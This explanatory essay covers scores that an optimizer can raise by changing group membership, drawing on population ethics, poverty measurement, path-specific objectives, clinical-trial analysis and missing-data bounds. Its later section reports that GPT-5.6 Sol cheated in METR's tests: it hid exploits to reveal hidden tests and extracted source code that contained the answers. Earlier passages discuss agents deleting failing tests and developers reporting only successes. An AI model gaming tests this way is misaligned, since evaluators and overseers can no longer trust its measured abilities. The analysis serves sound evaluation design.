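A developer of research agents can send many AI-written papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Conference decisions are unpredictable enough to make this realistic. In experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them.

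To avoid survivorship bias, one study chose its research questions first and reported every outcome. It took the questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of access to AI models. The researchers who wrote the original submissions graded the resulting papers and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are too few to estimate a success rate.

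Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite this work alongside InnovationEval as evidence of selective reporting, but selective reporting is not among the five recurring failures that Kirgis and colleagues identify. Those failures include poor judgement about what is worth publishing, reluctance to abandon dead ends and a tendency to forget instructions. The agents presented weak negative results as substantial findings, and their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. A developer who reported only successes would have had nothing to publish from either project.

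## Objectives that do not reward removing or adding members

Read-only tests and minimum participation rates limit who can change a group. An alternative would be a score that an optimizer can't raise by changing who belongs. A score is removal-proof if dropping a member can never raise it, and addition-proof if adding a member can never raise it. Many scores have one of these properties, but no useful score that depends only on the present members can have both.

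### Why a score of present members can't block both moves

Write f(G) for the score of a group G, and G − x for the same group without its member x. If the score is removal-proof, then

f(G − x) ≤ f(G)

But adding x to G − x gives G again, so if the score is also addition-proof, then

f(G) ≤ f(G − x)

If neither adding nor removing a member can raise a group's score, the group must score the same with or without that member. Every group must then have the same score, because a series of additions and removals can turn any group into any other. A class with marks of 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 would score the same as a class with five 10s. The score couldn't reward learning either, because raising a pupil's mark from 4 to 8 changes the list of marks in the same way as replacing that pupil with one who got an 8.

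| Score | Can removing a member raise it? | Can adding a member raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Yes, one below the average | Yes, one above the average |
| Lowest score in the group | Yes, the lowest scorer | No |
| Number of passes | No | Yes, any pass |
| Minus the number of failures | Yes, any failure | No |
| The same number for every group | No | No |

If an optimizer can only add members or only remove them, a designer can choose a score that doesn't reward that change. For example, an agent that can delete tests but not write them can't raise the number of passed tests by deleting any. Training for the worst-served users has the same weakness as using the group's lowest score, because the result can improve when those users leave. A useful score that rewards neither adding nor removing members has to depend on something besides the current members, such as who belonged earlier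 or what would have happened under a different action.

### Averages and early deaths

In population ethics, philosophers study a similar question about whole societies, which is how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. The members are people, and each person's score is their welfare, or how well their life goes. By convention, a life with welfare above zero is worth living and a life with welfare below zero is not.

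Ranking outcomes by average welfare can make the death of someone below the average count as an improvement. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, calls this the Early Death objection and finds versions of it in the work of Thomas Hurka and Derek Parfit. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gave an extreme case in which maximizing average happiness would let one person kill everyone else if doing so made the killer ecstatic.

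The objection depends on measuring welfare at a particular time. *Quasi-orderings and population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1996) gives an example with two people and two periods. Yuriko has a welfare of 20 in each period and Bruno has 5, but Bruno may die after the first.

| | Bruno lives | Bruno dies |
|---|---|---|
| Average welfare in the second period | 12.5 | 20 |
| Average welfare over whole lives | 25 | 22.5 |

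The lower row shows the average of each person's total welfare over both periods. Bruno is therefore included even if he dies early, and his early death lowers his total from 10 to 5. Grill thinks averaging over whole lives answers the objection. An earlier death still raises this average when a life is so bad that living longer would make it worse overall, but Grill finds it intuitive that dying earlier would be better in that case.

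An online service could measure its performance by adding up each user's satisfaction since joining, then averaging over everyone who ever joined. Driving away an unhappy user would stop that user's total from growing but wouldn't remove it from the average. This works only if even a disappointing month adds to the total.

Averaging lifetime welfare can still reward an early death, depending on how lives are counted. In Grill's example, one person lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. The other either lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 50 or dies at 70 with 48. Suppose we average the lifetime welfare of everyone alive in each year, then add up the yearly averages. If both live to 80, the total is 80 × 70 = 5,600. If one dies at 70, it is 70 × 69 + 10 × 90 = 5,730, so the early death raises the total even though it helps nobody. Grill avoids this by counting each life once, in the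 year it begins.

An average over whole lives still rewards choosing who joins, and it makes that choice depend on people it doesn't affect. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) imagine a parent with a welfare of 6 who can either raise a disabled child's welfare from 0 to 5 or use the same resources to have a second child with a welfare of 6. The only other person who ever lives is the ancient mathematician Euclid. If Euclid's welfare was 4, helping the first child gives an average of 5 and having the second gives 4. If Euclid's welfare was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, which favors having the second child. Critics call this the Egyptology objection, because whether we should have children could depend on findings about ancient Egypt.

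When average welfare is negative, adding a person whose life isn't worth living can raise it. If two people have welfare levels of 6 and −14, their average is −4, so adding a third person at −2 would count as an improvement.

### Totals and critical levels

When the objective is a total, each person contributes the same amount whoever else exists, but enough additional people can make up for almost any loss in individual welfare. A thousand people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 100,000, while a million people with 0.2 each have a total of 200,000. For any population with excellent lives, the total ranks some larger population with lives barely worth living as better, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. A service that maximizes total satisfaction could likewise favor a million barely satisfied users over a thousand delighted ones.

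One response is to subtract a fixed amount c, called the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding:

score = Σ (wᵢ − c)

Here wᵢ is person i's welfare. Adding a person whose welfare is above c raises the score, and adding a person whose welfare is below c lowers it. If c is positive, adding lives barely worth living does not raise the score, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

The formula has a drawback called the Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 30, one person with a welfare of −30 gives a score of −60, while four people with a welfare of 10 each give −80, so the formula ranks one miserable life above four lives worth living. Blackorby and colleagues accept this. They reply that the formula already counts adding people below the critical level as bad, and that the problem doesn't affect the best choice if some available outcome has an average welfare above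 that level.

If an optimizer's score is the sum of each current member's value minus a constant c, removing a member whose value is below c raises the score, and so does adding one whose value is above c. For software tests scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, setting c to 0 makes the score the number of passes, which rewards adding trivial tests. Setting c to 1 makes it minus the number of failures, which rewards deleting failing tests. Any value in between rewards both adding trivial tests and deleting failing ones.

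Sometimes the designer wants this. Benchmarks that subtract points for wrong answers use a critical level, with the attempted questions as members. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L, the total equals (1 + L) times the sum of (result − c), where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c = L/(1 + L). The penalty is meant to make a model abstain when its confidence is below c, which is the confidence threshold from the section on hard examples.

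### The case for using this family of formulas

Totals and critical-level scores are almost the only formulas that rank two outcomes without considering the welfare or existence of anyone who is equally well off in both. Blackorby and colleagues call this condition existence independence and illustrate it with space colonists who have permanently lost contact with Earth. When the colonists compare their options, they shouldn't need to know how many people live on Earth, or how well.

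The theorem adds four basic assumptions:

- An outcome is better if somebody gains and nobody loses.
- It doesn't matter which person has which level of welfare.
- Small changes in welfare don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
- For every population, there is some level of welfare at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse.

The only rankings that satisfy all these conditions are those that maximize

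Σ [g(wᵢ) − g(c)]

where g is a continuous function that rises with welfare. A suitable g can give extra weight to improvements for people who are badly off.

The level c must be the same for every population. If adding a person at level c leaves one population as good as before, it must do the same for every other population, because the existing people are equally well off with or without the new person, so the comparison can't depend on who they are or how many there are.

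Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, derive the same family from the assumption that the welfare of the dead doesn't affect the ranking. This assumption covers only people whose lives are already over in every outcome being compared, so someone who might die because of the choice still counts.

In a very large group, the average behaves much like a critical-level score. Adding a few members barely changes the mean, so the mean acts as a fixed critical level. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that the average view and critical-level views converge in this way when enough people are unaffected by a choice.

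Some philosophers avoid choosing a single c. *The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, examines views on which adding a person whose welfare falls within a certain range makes an outcome neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. The proof above doesn't apply to such views, because it assumes that every group's score is a number. But in the version in the 1996 paper by Blackorby and colleagues, adding a person above the range still makes the outcome better, and adding a person below it makes the outcome worse. Within the range, that version doesn't rank the two outcomes, so an optimizer would need a further rule to choose between them, and that rule could again reward adding or removing people.

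### Adding up the averages of several groups

Grill proposes a compromise between averages and totals. It averages the lifetime welfare of everyone born in the same period, such as a year, then adds up the averages for all periods. The value of a life today therefore doesn't depend on welfare in ancient Egypt, and a long future still counts for more than a short one. Economists who model climate policy often use similar sums, mainly for convenience.

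Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, object that this formula can count a change that harms everybody as an improvement. In their three-person example, the change delays one person's birth until the second period.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Person i | 11, born in period 2 | 10, born in period 2 |
| Person j | 21, born in period 1 | 20, born in period 2 |
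| Person k | 31, born in period 1 | 30, born in period 1 |
| Average for period 1 | 26 | 30 |
| Average for period 2 | 11 | 15 |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |

Everyone loses 1, yet the sum of averages rises by 8. This is another case of the Will Rogers phenomenon. Person j was below the average for period 1 and is above the average for period 2, so moving j from period 1 to period 2 raises both averages. The total falls from 63 to 60 and the overall average from 21 to 20, so an optimizer maximizing either one would have rejected the change.

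Tarsney and colleagues argue that any formula that adds up the averages of several groups has this flaw, as long as people can move between groups. The only exceptions are putting everybody in one group, which gives the ordinary average, and putting each person in a separate group, which gives the total. A benchmark score that gives equal weight to each category's average has the same flaw, because an agent that can relabel tasks could raise the score while doing slightly worse on every task.

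They also doubt that the formula answers the Egyptology objection. The welfare of ancient Egyptians still affects whether a birth in Mesoamerica at the time counts as good or bad, even though the two peoples had no contact. If the averages include other species, parents might even have reason to avoid having a child in a year when cicadas hatch, since the child would raise the average of a much larger group by less.

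### When deaths lower the poverty rate

Economists have tried to correct poverty measures by counting people who have died. If 20 people in a population of 100 are poor and five of them die, the poverty rate falls from 20% to 15.8% (15 out of 95). *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2003) points out that all commonly used poverty measures have this defect, including those that account for how poor each person is.

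One way to keep a poverty rate from falling when poor people die is to keep counting people who died early. The measure sets a normal lifespan, such as 80 years, and includes everyone who would still be alive if they had lived that long. It assigns each dead person a fictitious income based on their income in life, and if that income was steady, the fictitious one is never higher. People who were never poor in life are not counted as poor after death. If the poor live for 40 years and others for 80, a stable population has one dead poor person to count for each living one. A population with 20 living poor people and 80 others then has an adjusted poverty rate of 40/120, or 33.3%.

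*Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox* (Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere, 2012) objects that assigning people who died early their former incomes treats being dead as equivalent to being alive and poor. An epidemic could then kill many poor people and leave measured poverty unchanged. The paper instead assigns everyone who died early the income at which a person would be indifferent between living on and dying. If that income is below the poverty line, every early death adds to measured poverty. In 2006, 20.8% of Belgians aged 60 or over were poor. Counting the early dead at their former incomes raised this rate by about one percentage point, while using the indifference income raised it by six to seven points.

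Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2021), in *Too Young to Die*, don't use fictitious incomes at all. They treat early death as a deprivation in itself and calculate

(poor + γ × dead) / (poor + not poor + dead)

where "dead" means people who would still be under a chosen age, such as 50, and γ is the weight of a year lost to death relative to a year in poverty. The table applies each method to the population of 100, assuming that the indifference income is below the poverty line and that all five deaths are early enough to count.

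| Treatment of the dead | Rate if five poor people die | Rate if five others die |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 15.8% | 21.1% |
| Kanbur and Mukherjee | 20% | 20% |
| Lefebvre and colleagues | 20% | 25% |
| Baland and colleagues, γ = 1 | 20% | 25% |
| Baland and colleagues, γ = 2 | 25% | 30% |

None of the three remedies lets the death of a poor person lower the rate. Baland and colleagues insist that the weight γ should be at least 1, because with a lower weight, a policy that merely kept a poor person alive for another year would raise measured deprivation.

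They also show why averaging the poverty rate with a separate death rate doesn't work. Imagine a society with two newborns who aren't poor and two one-year-olds who are. The poverty rate is 50% and nobody has died, so the average of the two rates is 25%. If one poor child had died, the poverty rate would be 33% and the death rate 25%, for an average of 29%. If both had died, the rates would be 0% and 50%, for an average of 25% again. The second death appears to be an improvement because the poverty rate covers only the living, while the death rate covers everyone. Using the same denominator for both rates avoids this.

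Poverty measures that leave out early deaths miss a large loss. In 113 low- and middle-income countries in 2015, people spent about 703 million person-years in extreme poverty and lost another 402 million to early death. In Botswana, extreme poverty fell from 33.6% to 29.5% between 1990 and 2000, but life expectancy also fell, from 63.6 to 45.6 years, and the measure that combines poverty and early death stayed roughly constant.

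Baland and colleagues offer two versions of their index. The first adds one lost year in each year that the dead person should still have been alive. The second counts all the lost years in the year of death. After Haiti's 2010 earthquake, the second version jumped and then returned to its trend, while the first rose less but stayed high for several years. An optimizer that looks only one year ahead would be penalized for the full loss from a removal only under the second version.

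### Scoring members who have left

The same approach works for any average. Keep the original list of n members, and give each departed member a score of d. If a member would have scored y by staying, the departure changes the average by

(d − y)/n

A departure therefore can't raise the average if d is no higher than y and nobody else's score changes. In the first section's example of ten users, the two who left had last rated the service 3. Scoring them at 3 gives an average of 6.6 and scoring them at 0 gives 6.0, both below the original 7. Leaving them out gave 7.5.

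A departed user's last rating may be too high a value for d. If a company can predict that a user who now gives it a 6 will soon give it a 2, it gains by driving that user away while the 6 is still on record. Setting d to the lowest possible score removes this incentive without requiring anyone to predict future ratings. Evaluators do the same when they count missing results as failures.

Even giving departed users the lowest score doesn't deter every removal. If the two unhappy users took up much of the company's support staff's time, their departure might raise the other eight ratings from 8 to 9. The average over the original ten, with the departed users counted as 0, would then be 7.2, which is still higher than 7. This increase comes from eight people being better off, so it isn't a composition effect. Whether their gain justifies the loss to the other two is a question of fairness,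 and a rule for counting members can't settle it.

The list of members also has to be set before the optimizer can influence who is on it. If a service is permanently scored on everyone who joins, it has a reason to turn away people who look hard to please, as some surgeons turned away high-risk patients. But if the list never grows, the service gets no credit for helping anyone new.

### Rewarding a service for trapping its users

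A low score for departures creates an incentive to stop people from leaving. Suppose a user would rate a service 4 and a rival 9. If a departure scores 0, the service scores higher by making the account hard to close, even though the user would be happier with the rival. Departures sometimes helped users in Su and Dean's simulated market, so penalizing every departure could make people worse off.

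Raising d, the score assigned to people who leave, reduces the incentive to keep members but brings back the incentive to remove them. An optimizer gains by removing anyone who would score below d and by keeping anyone who would score above it. Both incentives disappear only if each person who leaves is assigned exactly the score they would have given by staying, which nobody observes.

Kanbur and Mukherjee encounter this problem when they consider migration. They tentatively suggest giving emigrants an income exactly at the poverty line for the years they spend abroad, so that those years add nothing to poverty. If five of the 20 poor people emigrated, measured poverty would fall to 15 out of 100, or 15%. That is lower than the 15.8% from leaving them out, so a government could improve its figures by driving poor people abroad.

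Scoring a death is easier than scoring a departure from a website, because people are rarely better off dead, so a low score for an early death is usually fair. Leaving a website may be good or bad for the person. A designer could give a low score when the service expels someone and a neutral score when the person chooses to leave, but an optimizer could then make the service unpleasant enough that people choose to leave.

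Measuring how people fare after they leave would avoid much of this problem. If the score included the user's rating of 9 for the rival, it would rise when that user left, but it would fall if the optimizer drove away someone with nowhere better to go. Hospital records make this possible for patients, but an online service seldom learns what happens to its former users.

### Giving no credit for gains that run through membership

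A designer can exclude any gain that an optimizer makes by changing who belongs, instead of changing the score of those who leave. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed a general method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The method applies to parts of the world they call delicate, where it is hard to say what the right state is and deliberate interference could easily do harm. Their main example is people's preferences, but group membership also fits this description.

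The method starts from a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows show what affects what. For an online service, the relevant paths might be:

- action → quality of service → score
- action → who stays → score
- action → quality of service → who stays → score

An optimizer can have an incentive to control something in the diagram if and only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to the score. Here two paths pass through membership, so the optimizer may have a reason to influence who stays. Removing the arrows from action to membership and from quality to membership leaves only the top path, which does not pass through membership.

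To score an action without those arrows, the designer asks what would have happened to membership under a default action, such as shipping no update. Write a for the action, ā for the default, and M(a) for the membership that results from a. An ordinary optimizer maximizes

score(a, M(a))

and an optimizer with a path-specific objective maximizes

score(a, M(ā))

In the ten-user example, all ten would have stayed without the update, so the designer scores the update as though all ten were still there. Eight would rate it 7.5, and if the other two would have rated it 1, the average is 6.2. Since this is below 7, the optimizer rejects the update.

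This also removes the incentive to trap users. A user who would have left under the default action is not in M(ā) whatever the service does, so making the account hard to close does not improve the metric. A fixed list would still count that user.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default membership. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy that the designer trusts. If that is too difficult, the designer can use a simple rule for how membership normally changes, or freeze membership at its current state. Freezing it at the start amounts to using a fixed list. In every case, the estimate must not depend on the optimizer's action, or the incentive to change membership would return.

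### The counterfactual problem

M(ā) and a come from different scenarios. In the example, the designer needs to know how two people would rate an update if they had stayed, but the update makes them leave. A randomized trial doesn't help. It can show ratings and departures with and without the update, but not how the membership that would have existed without the update would rate it.

Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effects they need, except over a single step. Quality affects the score both directly and through who stays, and only the direct effect should count. Changing quality in an experiment changes both at once. A designer can calculate the direct effect in a simulation, or estimate it with further assumptions, but the accuracy of the result depends on the simulation or the assumptions. Someone also has to draw the causal diagram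 and decide which parts of the world are delicate.

### Why membership may change anyway

A path-specific objective removes a reason to change something but doesn't prevent the change. Farquhar and colleagues show this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as though the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way.

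But if this agent pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short way, because the path is now clear. Its objective gives it no reason to help the person out. If such an agent ran an online service, it wouldn't drive users away to raise its average, but it might have no reason to win back users who had already left.

The method also did not stop all unwanted change when Farquhar and colleagues tested it on the simulated news site built by Krueger and colleagues. They removed the incentive to change users' preferences, and preferences then drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Training took less than 15% longer. Some drift remained, since even random recommendations change the simulated users' tastes. (Swapping learners between environments slowed the drift at first but increased it later.)

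This test provides little evidence about membership because the researchers deliberately left loyalty unprotected. They thought it acceptable for a site to gain loyal users by serving them well. As they expected, the method hardly affected how fast the mix of users changed.

Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but is unlikely to open through random fumbling. Proving that a real system is stable is an open problem. The membership of an online service may well be unstable, since the feedback loop described by Hashimoto and colleagues drives out a minority even though nobody wants it to leave.

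Suppose ten users each rate a service 7, and an update would raise nine of the ratings to 8 and lower the tenth to 2. An optimizer that has to count all ten users still ships the update, because the average rises to 7.4, and the tenth user then leaves. The departure played no part in the decision. But if the next decision starts from the current membership by default, it includes only the nine who remain, so the needs of people like the tenth user count for less. Freezing membership at the original ten would keep that user's needs in every later decision, but it would also keep counting people who would have left anyway.

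## Evaluations that account for every excluded case

A path-specific objective needs an estimate of who would have belonged to the group under a default action. An evaluator can often avoid making that estimate by using a fixed list, such as the read-only tests in the section on coding agents.

But a list only determines who counts, and the evaluator still has to decide how to score patients who move away or AI agent runs that crash. That decision can change the result greatly, as METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

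### Counting patients where they were assigned

Clinical trials have long used fixed lists of patients. Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 patients to surgery and 100 to drugs, and 20 in each group die within a year. Ten of the deaths in the surgery group occur while patients are waiting for their operation.

| Who counts | Deaths with surgery | Deaths with drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as assigned | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
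| Only patients who got the planned treatment | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Everyone, by the treatment they actually got | 10 of 90 (11%) | 30 of 110 (27%) |

Surgery made no difference here, but it looks very effective in the lower two rows because patients have to survive the wait to count as surgical patients.

Intention-to-treat analysis keeps every patient in the group to which the researchers assigned them, whatever happens afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, and this rule keeps them that way.

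The Coronary Drug Project, an American trial that reported these results in 1980, shows how badly a comparison can mislead when it leaves out some of the people assigned to a treatment. Among men assigned to clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, 15.0% of those who took at least 80% of their doses died within five years, compared with 24.6% of those who took less. The men assigned to a placebo showed the same pattern, with death rates of 15.1% and 28.3%, so the difference is not evidence that the drug worked. Men who took their pills reliably were evidently healthier in other ways. When the researchers compared all the men by assigned group, about 20% of the clofibrate group and 21% of the placebo group had died.

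Intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of prescribing a treatment when some patients won't take it, so it can't show what the treatment does for those who do. If a drug cuts the risk of death from 20% to 10%, but only half of the patients assigned to it take it, the trial will show a fall to about 15%. Underestimating a treatment's effect may be fairly safe in most trials, but it is dangerous in a trial meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, because any two drugs look alike if enough patients stop taking them.

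An evaluator of AI agents can follow the same rule by listing every planned run and counting each one, whether it finishes, crashes or ends in a refusal. The score then measures what a user gets from the whole system, not how well the model works when nothing breaks.

The rule also can't supply a missing result. If a patient moves abroad, the researchers still know which group the patient belongs to, but not whether the patient is alive.

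### Three scores for the same 100 runs

Suppose an evaluator plans 100 runs of a coding agent and excludes ten. The agent passes 63 of the other 90.

| Treatment of the ten excluded runs | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 63/90 | 70% |
| Count them as failures | 63/100 | 63% |
| Count them as passes | 73/100 | 73% |

Dropping the ten runs amounts to assuming that the agent would have passed seven of them, the same rate as for the rest. That is reasonable if a power cut ended the runs, since a power cut is as likely to hit an easy task as a hard one, but not if they ran out of time, because those tasks were probably harder than average.

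If excluded runs count as failures, an agent can't raise its score by getting a run excluded, so 63% is the safest figure for training or ranking. But it underestimates the agent's ability if the evaluator's own software caused some of the exclusions.

The third option is to report both extremes. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, and the results are known as worst-case bounds. If the evaluator counts a share c of the runs and the agent passes a share p of those, the pass rate on the full list must lie between

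cp and cp + (1 − c)

If an evaluation excludes 10% of runs and 70% of the rest pass, the overall pass rate is between 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, counting every excluded run as a failure, and 63% + 10% = 73%, counting every one as a pass. The gap between these bounds always equals the excluded share. Running more tests shrinks the ordinary margin of error but not this gap, so an evaluator with 1,000 exclusions in 10,000 runs still has a ten-point range.

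Knowing why runs are missing can narrow the range. If a power cut ended four of the ten missing runs, the evaluator can reasonably drop those four and apply the bounds to the other six. The pass rate then lies between 63/96 (65.6%) and 69/96 (71.9%).

Worst-case bounds work only if the score has limits. A test scored from 0 to 1 has them, but an excluded person's income could be almost anything, so the upper bound on average income may be useless.

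### Narrower bounds for comparing two groups

Comparisons are harder because both groups may have missing members. Suppose a company randomly gives 1,000 users the old version of its service and 1,000 users a new one. A month later, it surveys everyone who still uses the service.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users remaining | 800 | 760 |
| Satisfied users | 480 | 494 |
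| Satisfied share of those remaining | 60% | 65% |
| Worst-case bounds for all 1,000 | 48% to 68% | 49.4% to 73.4% |

The new version looks five percentage points better among the remaining users. For all users, the worst-case bounds range from 18.6 points worse to 25.4 points better.

In 2009, the economist David Lee derived much narrower bounds by also assuming that the treatment changes who is counted in only one direction. In this example, the new version may drive some users away, but it must not keep anyone who would have left the old one.

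If that holds, everyone who stayed with the new version would also have stayed with the old one. The two groups were similar at the start, so about 760 of the old version's 800 remaining users would have stayed with either version, and the other 40 would have left the new one. Nobody knows which 40. If all of them were satisfied, removing them leaves 440 satisfied users out of 760, or 57.9%. If none of them were, it leaves 480 out of 760, or 63.2%. Compared with those figures, the new version's 65% is an improvement of between 1.8 and 7.1 points. (Sampling error could still account for a few points in groups this small.)

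Lee applied the method to the Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young Americans. Applicants were assigned at random, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme helped people find jobs. About four years later, 60.7% of the programme group had work, compared with 56.6% of the control group. Lee therefore removed the highest-paid 6.8% of the programme group's workers to get a lower bound on the programme's effect on wages, and the lowest-paid 6.8% to get an upper bound. The bounds were a loss of about 2% and a gain of about 9%. Worst-case bounds were about 14 times as wide.

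The assumption can fail without changing the totals. If a redesign keeps 100 users who would otherwise have left and drives away 140 others, the net loss is still 40 users. The calculation would be the same, but the true effect could lie outside the bounds.

Lee's bounds also cover only the people who would stay in either case. They leave out the 40 users whom the new version drove away, so a company that relies on these bounds alone could approve an update that was terrible for those users.

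### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol concerned its best-known metric, the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. This is the length of task that a model has an estimated 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert needs, which may be much longer than the AI takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures this. It runs a model six times on each task, which makes about 1,000 runs in total, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

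chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

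| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, whereas METR (2026) had put the usual error bars on its time horizons at a factor of about two in each direction. The choice also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

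### Why discarding runs gave such a wide interval

When the cheating runs are discarded, the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding those runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so the curve extends far beyond the remaining tasks.

A time horizon extrapolated beyond the longest counted task is unstable. Suppose a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks and 80% of four-hour tasks, and tasks longer than four hours are excluded. The curve through these two points reaches 50% at about 43 hours, which is the model's time horizon. If the model had passed 76% of the four-hour tasks, its time horizon would be about 18 hours, and if it had passed 84%, about 285 hours.

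A worse result on short tasks can even lengthen the horizon. If the model passed only 86% of the one-hour tasks and 80% of the four-hour ones, the curve would fall more slowly and reach 50% at about 350 hours. METR's curve uses far more tasks, so it should be more stable. But because a worse result can lengthen the horizon, counting every doubtful run as a failure, then as a success, doesn't always give true bounds on a time horizon, although it does on a pass rate.

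The curve also assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of the time humans need to complete them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, though the assumption held fairly well elsewhere. That range is well below the one that mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result is a reason for caution about extending the curve to task lengths with no data.

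### Why METR trusted none of the three figures

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, because the result depends so heavily on how METR detects and scores cheating. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Two of the figures are far above that limit, and the interval around the lowest figure extends to 40 hours.

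Each scoring rule is also a biased measure of ability. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for answers it got by cheating. Discarding the runs with cheating makes a model look too capable if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve.

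All three figures depend on METR noticing the cheating. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. A run with undetected cheating counts as a success under every rule, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR adds that its prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Changing the wording could therefore change a model's measured time horizon without any change in its capability.

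METR instead relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That conclusion seems reasonable, but it rests partly on figures from the company that made the model.

### METR's later evaluations

METR doesn't seem to have changed its standard rule after this. In its September 2026 description of the method, reviewers still rescored flagged runs. But METR did change the evidence it used to assess new models.

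For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, but also ran a few tests of its own. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, one of them a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on performance in the same contest and information from Anthropic.

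Reviewers can examine a handful of long runs much more closely than a thousand, so cheating may be easier to spot. But with few tasks, one lucky result matters more. Using a company's own scores also gives the company some influence over which results count, although the company would have difficulty hiding much among 212 benchmarks.

METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Longer tasks should reduce the need to extend the curve beyond the data, but an evaluator still has to decide how to score a run in which the model cheated.

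METR's policy is to publish a public model's time horizon once it has an estimate it considers reliable. Its list of updates in September did not include GPT-5.6 Sol. Withholding an unreliable estimate is sensible, but if the models that cheat most are missing from the chart, the trend describes only the models METR can measure. METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

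### Checking whether a treatment changed who was counted

A company often first learns about missing cases from an uneven split. Suppose it assigns users to two versions of a website with equal probability, and its results include 5,000 users of the old version and 4,700 of the new one. For an even split, the chi-square statistic, which compares the observed counts with the expected ones, is

(5,000 − 4,700)² / (5,000 + 4,700) = 9.3

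Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002). Analysts call such a gap a sample ratio mismatch. Either the assignment was faulty or the new version changed who was counted, so the company shouldn't trust the comparison until it knows which.

The mismatch can be large enough to reverse a result. If 3,000 of 5,000 users are satisfied with the old version and 2,900 of 4,700 are satisfied with the new one, the satisfaction rate rises from 60% to 61.7% even though 100 fewer users are satisfied.

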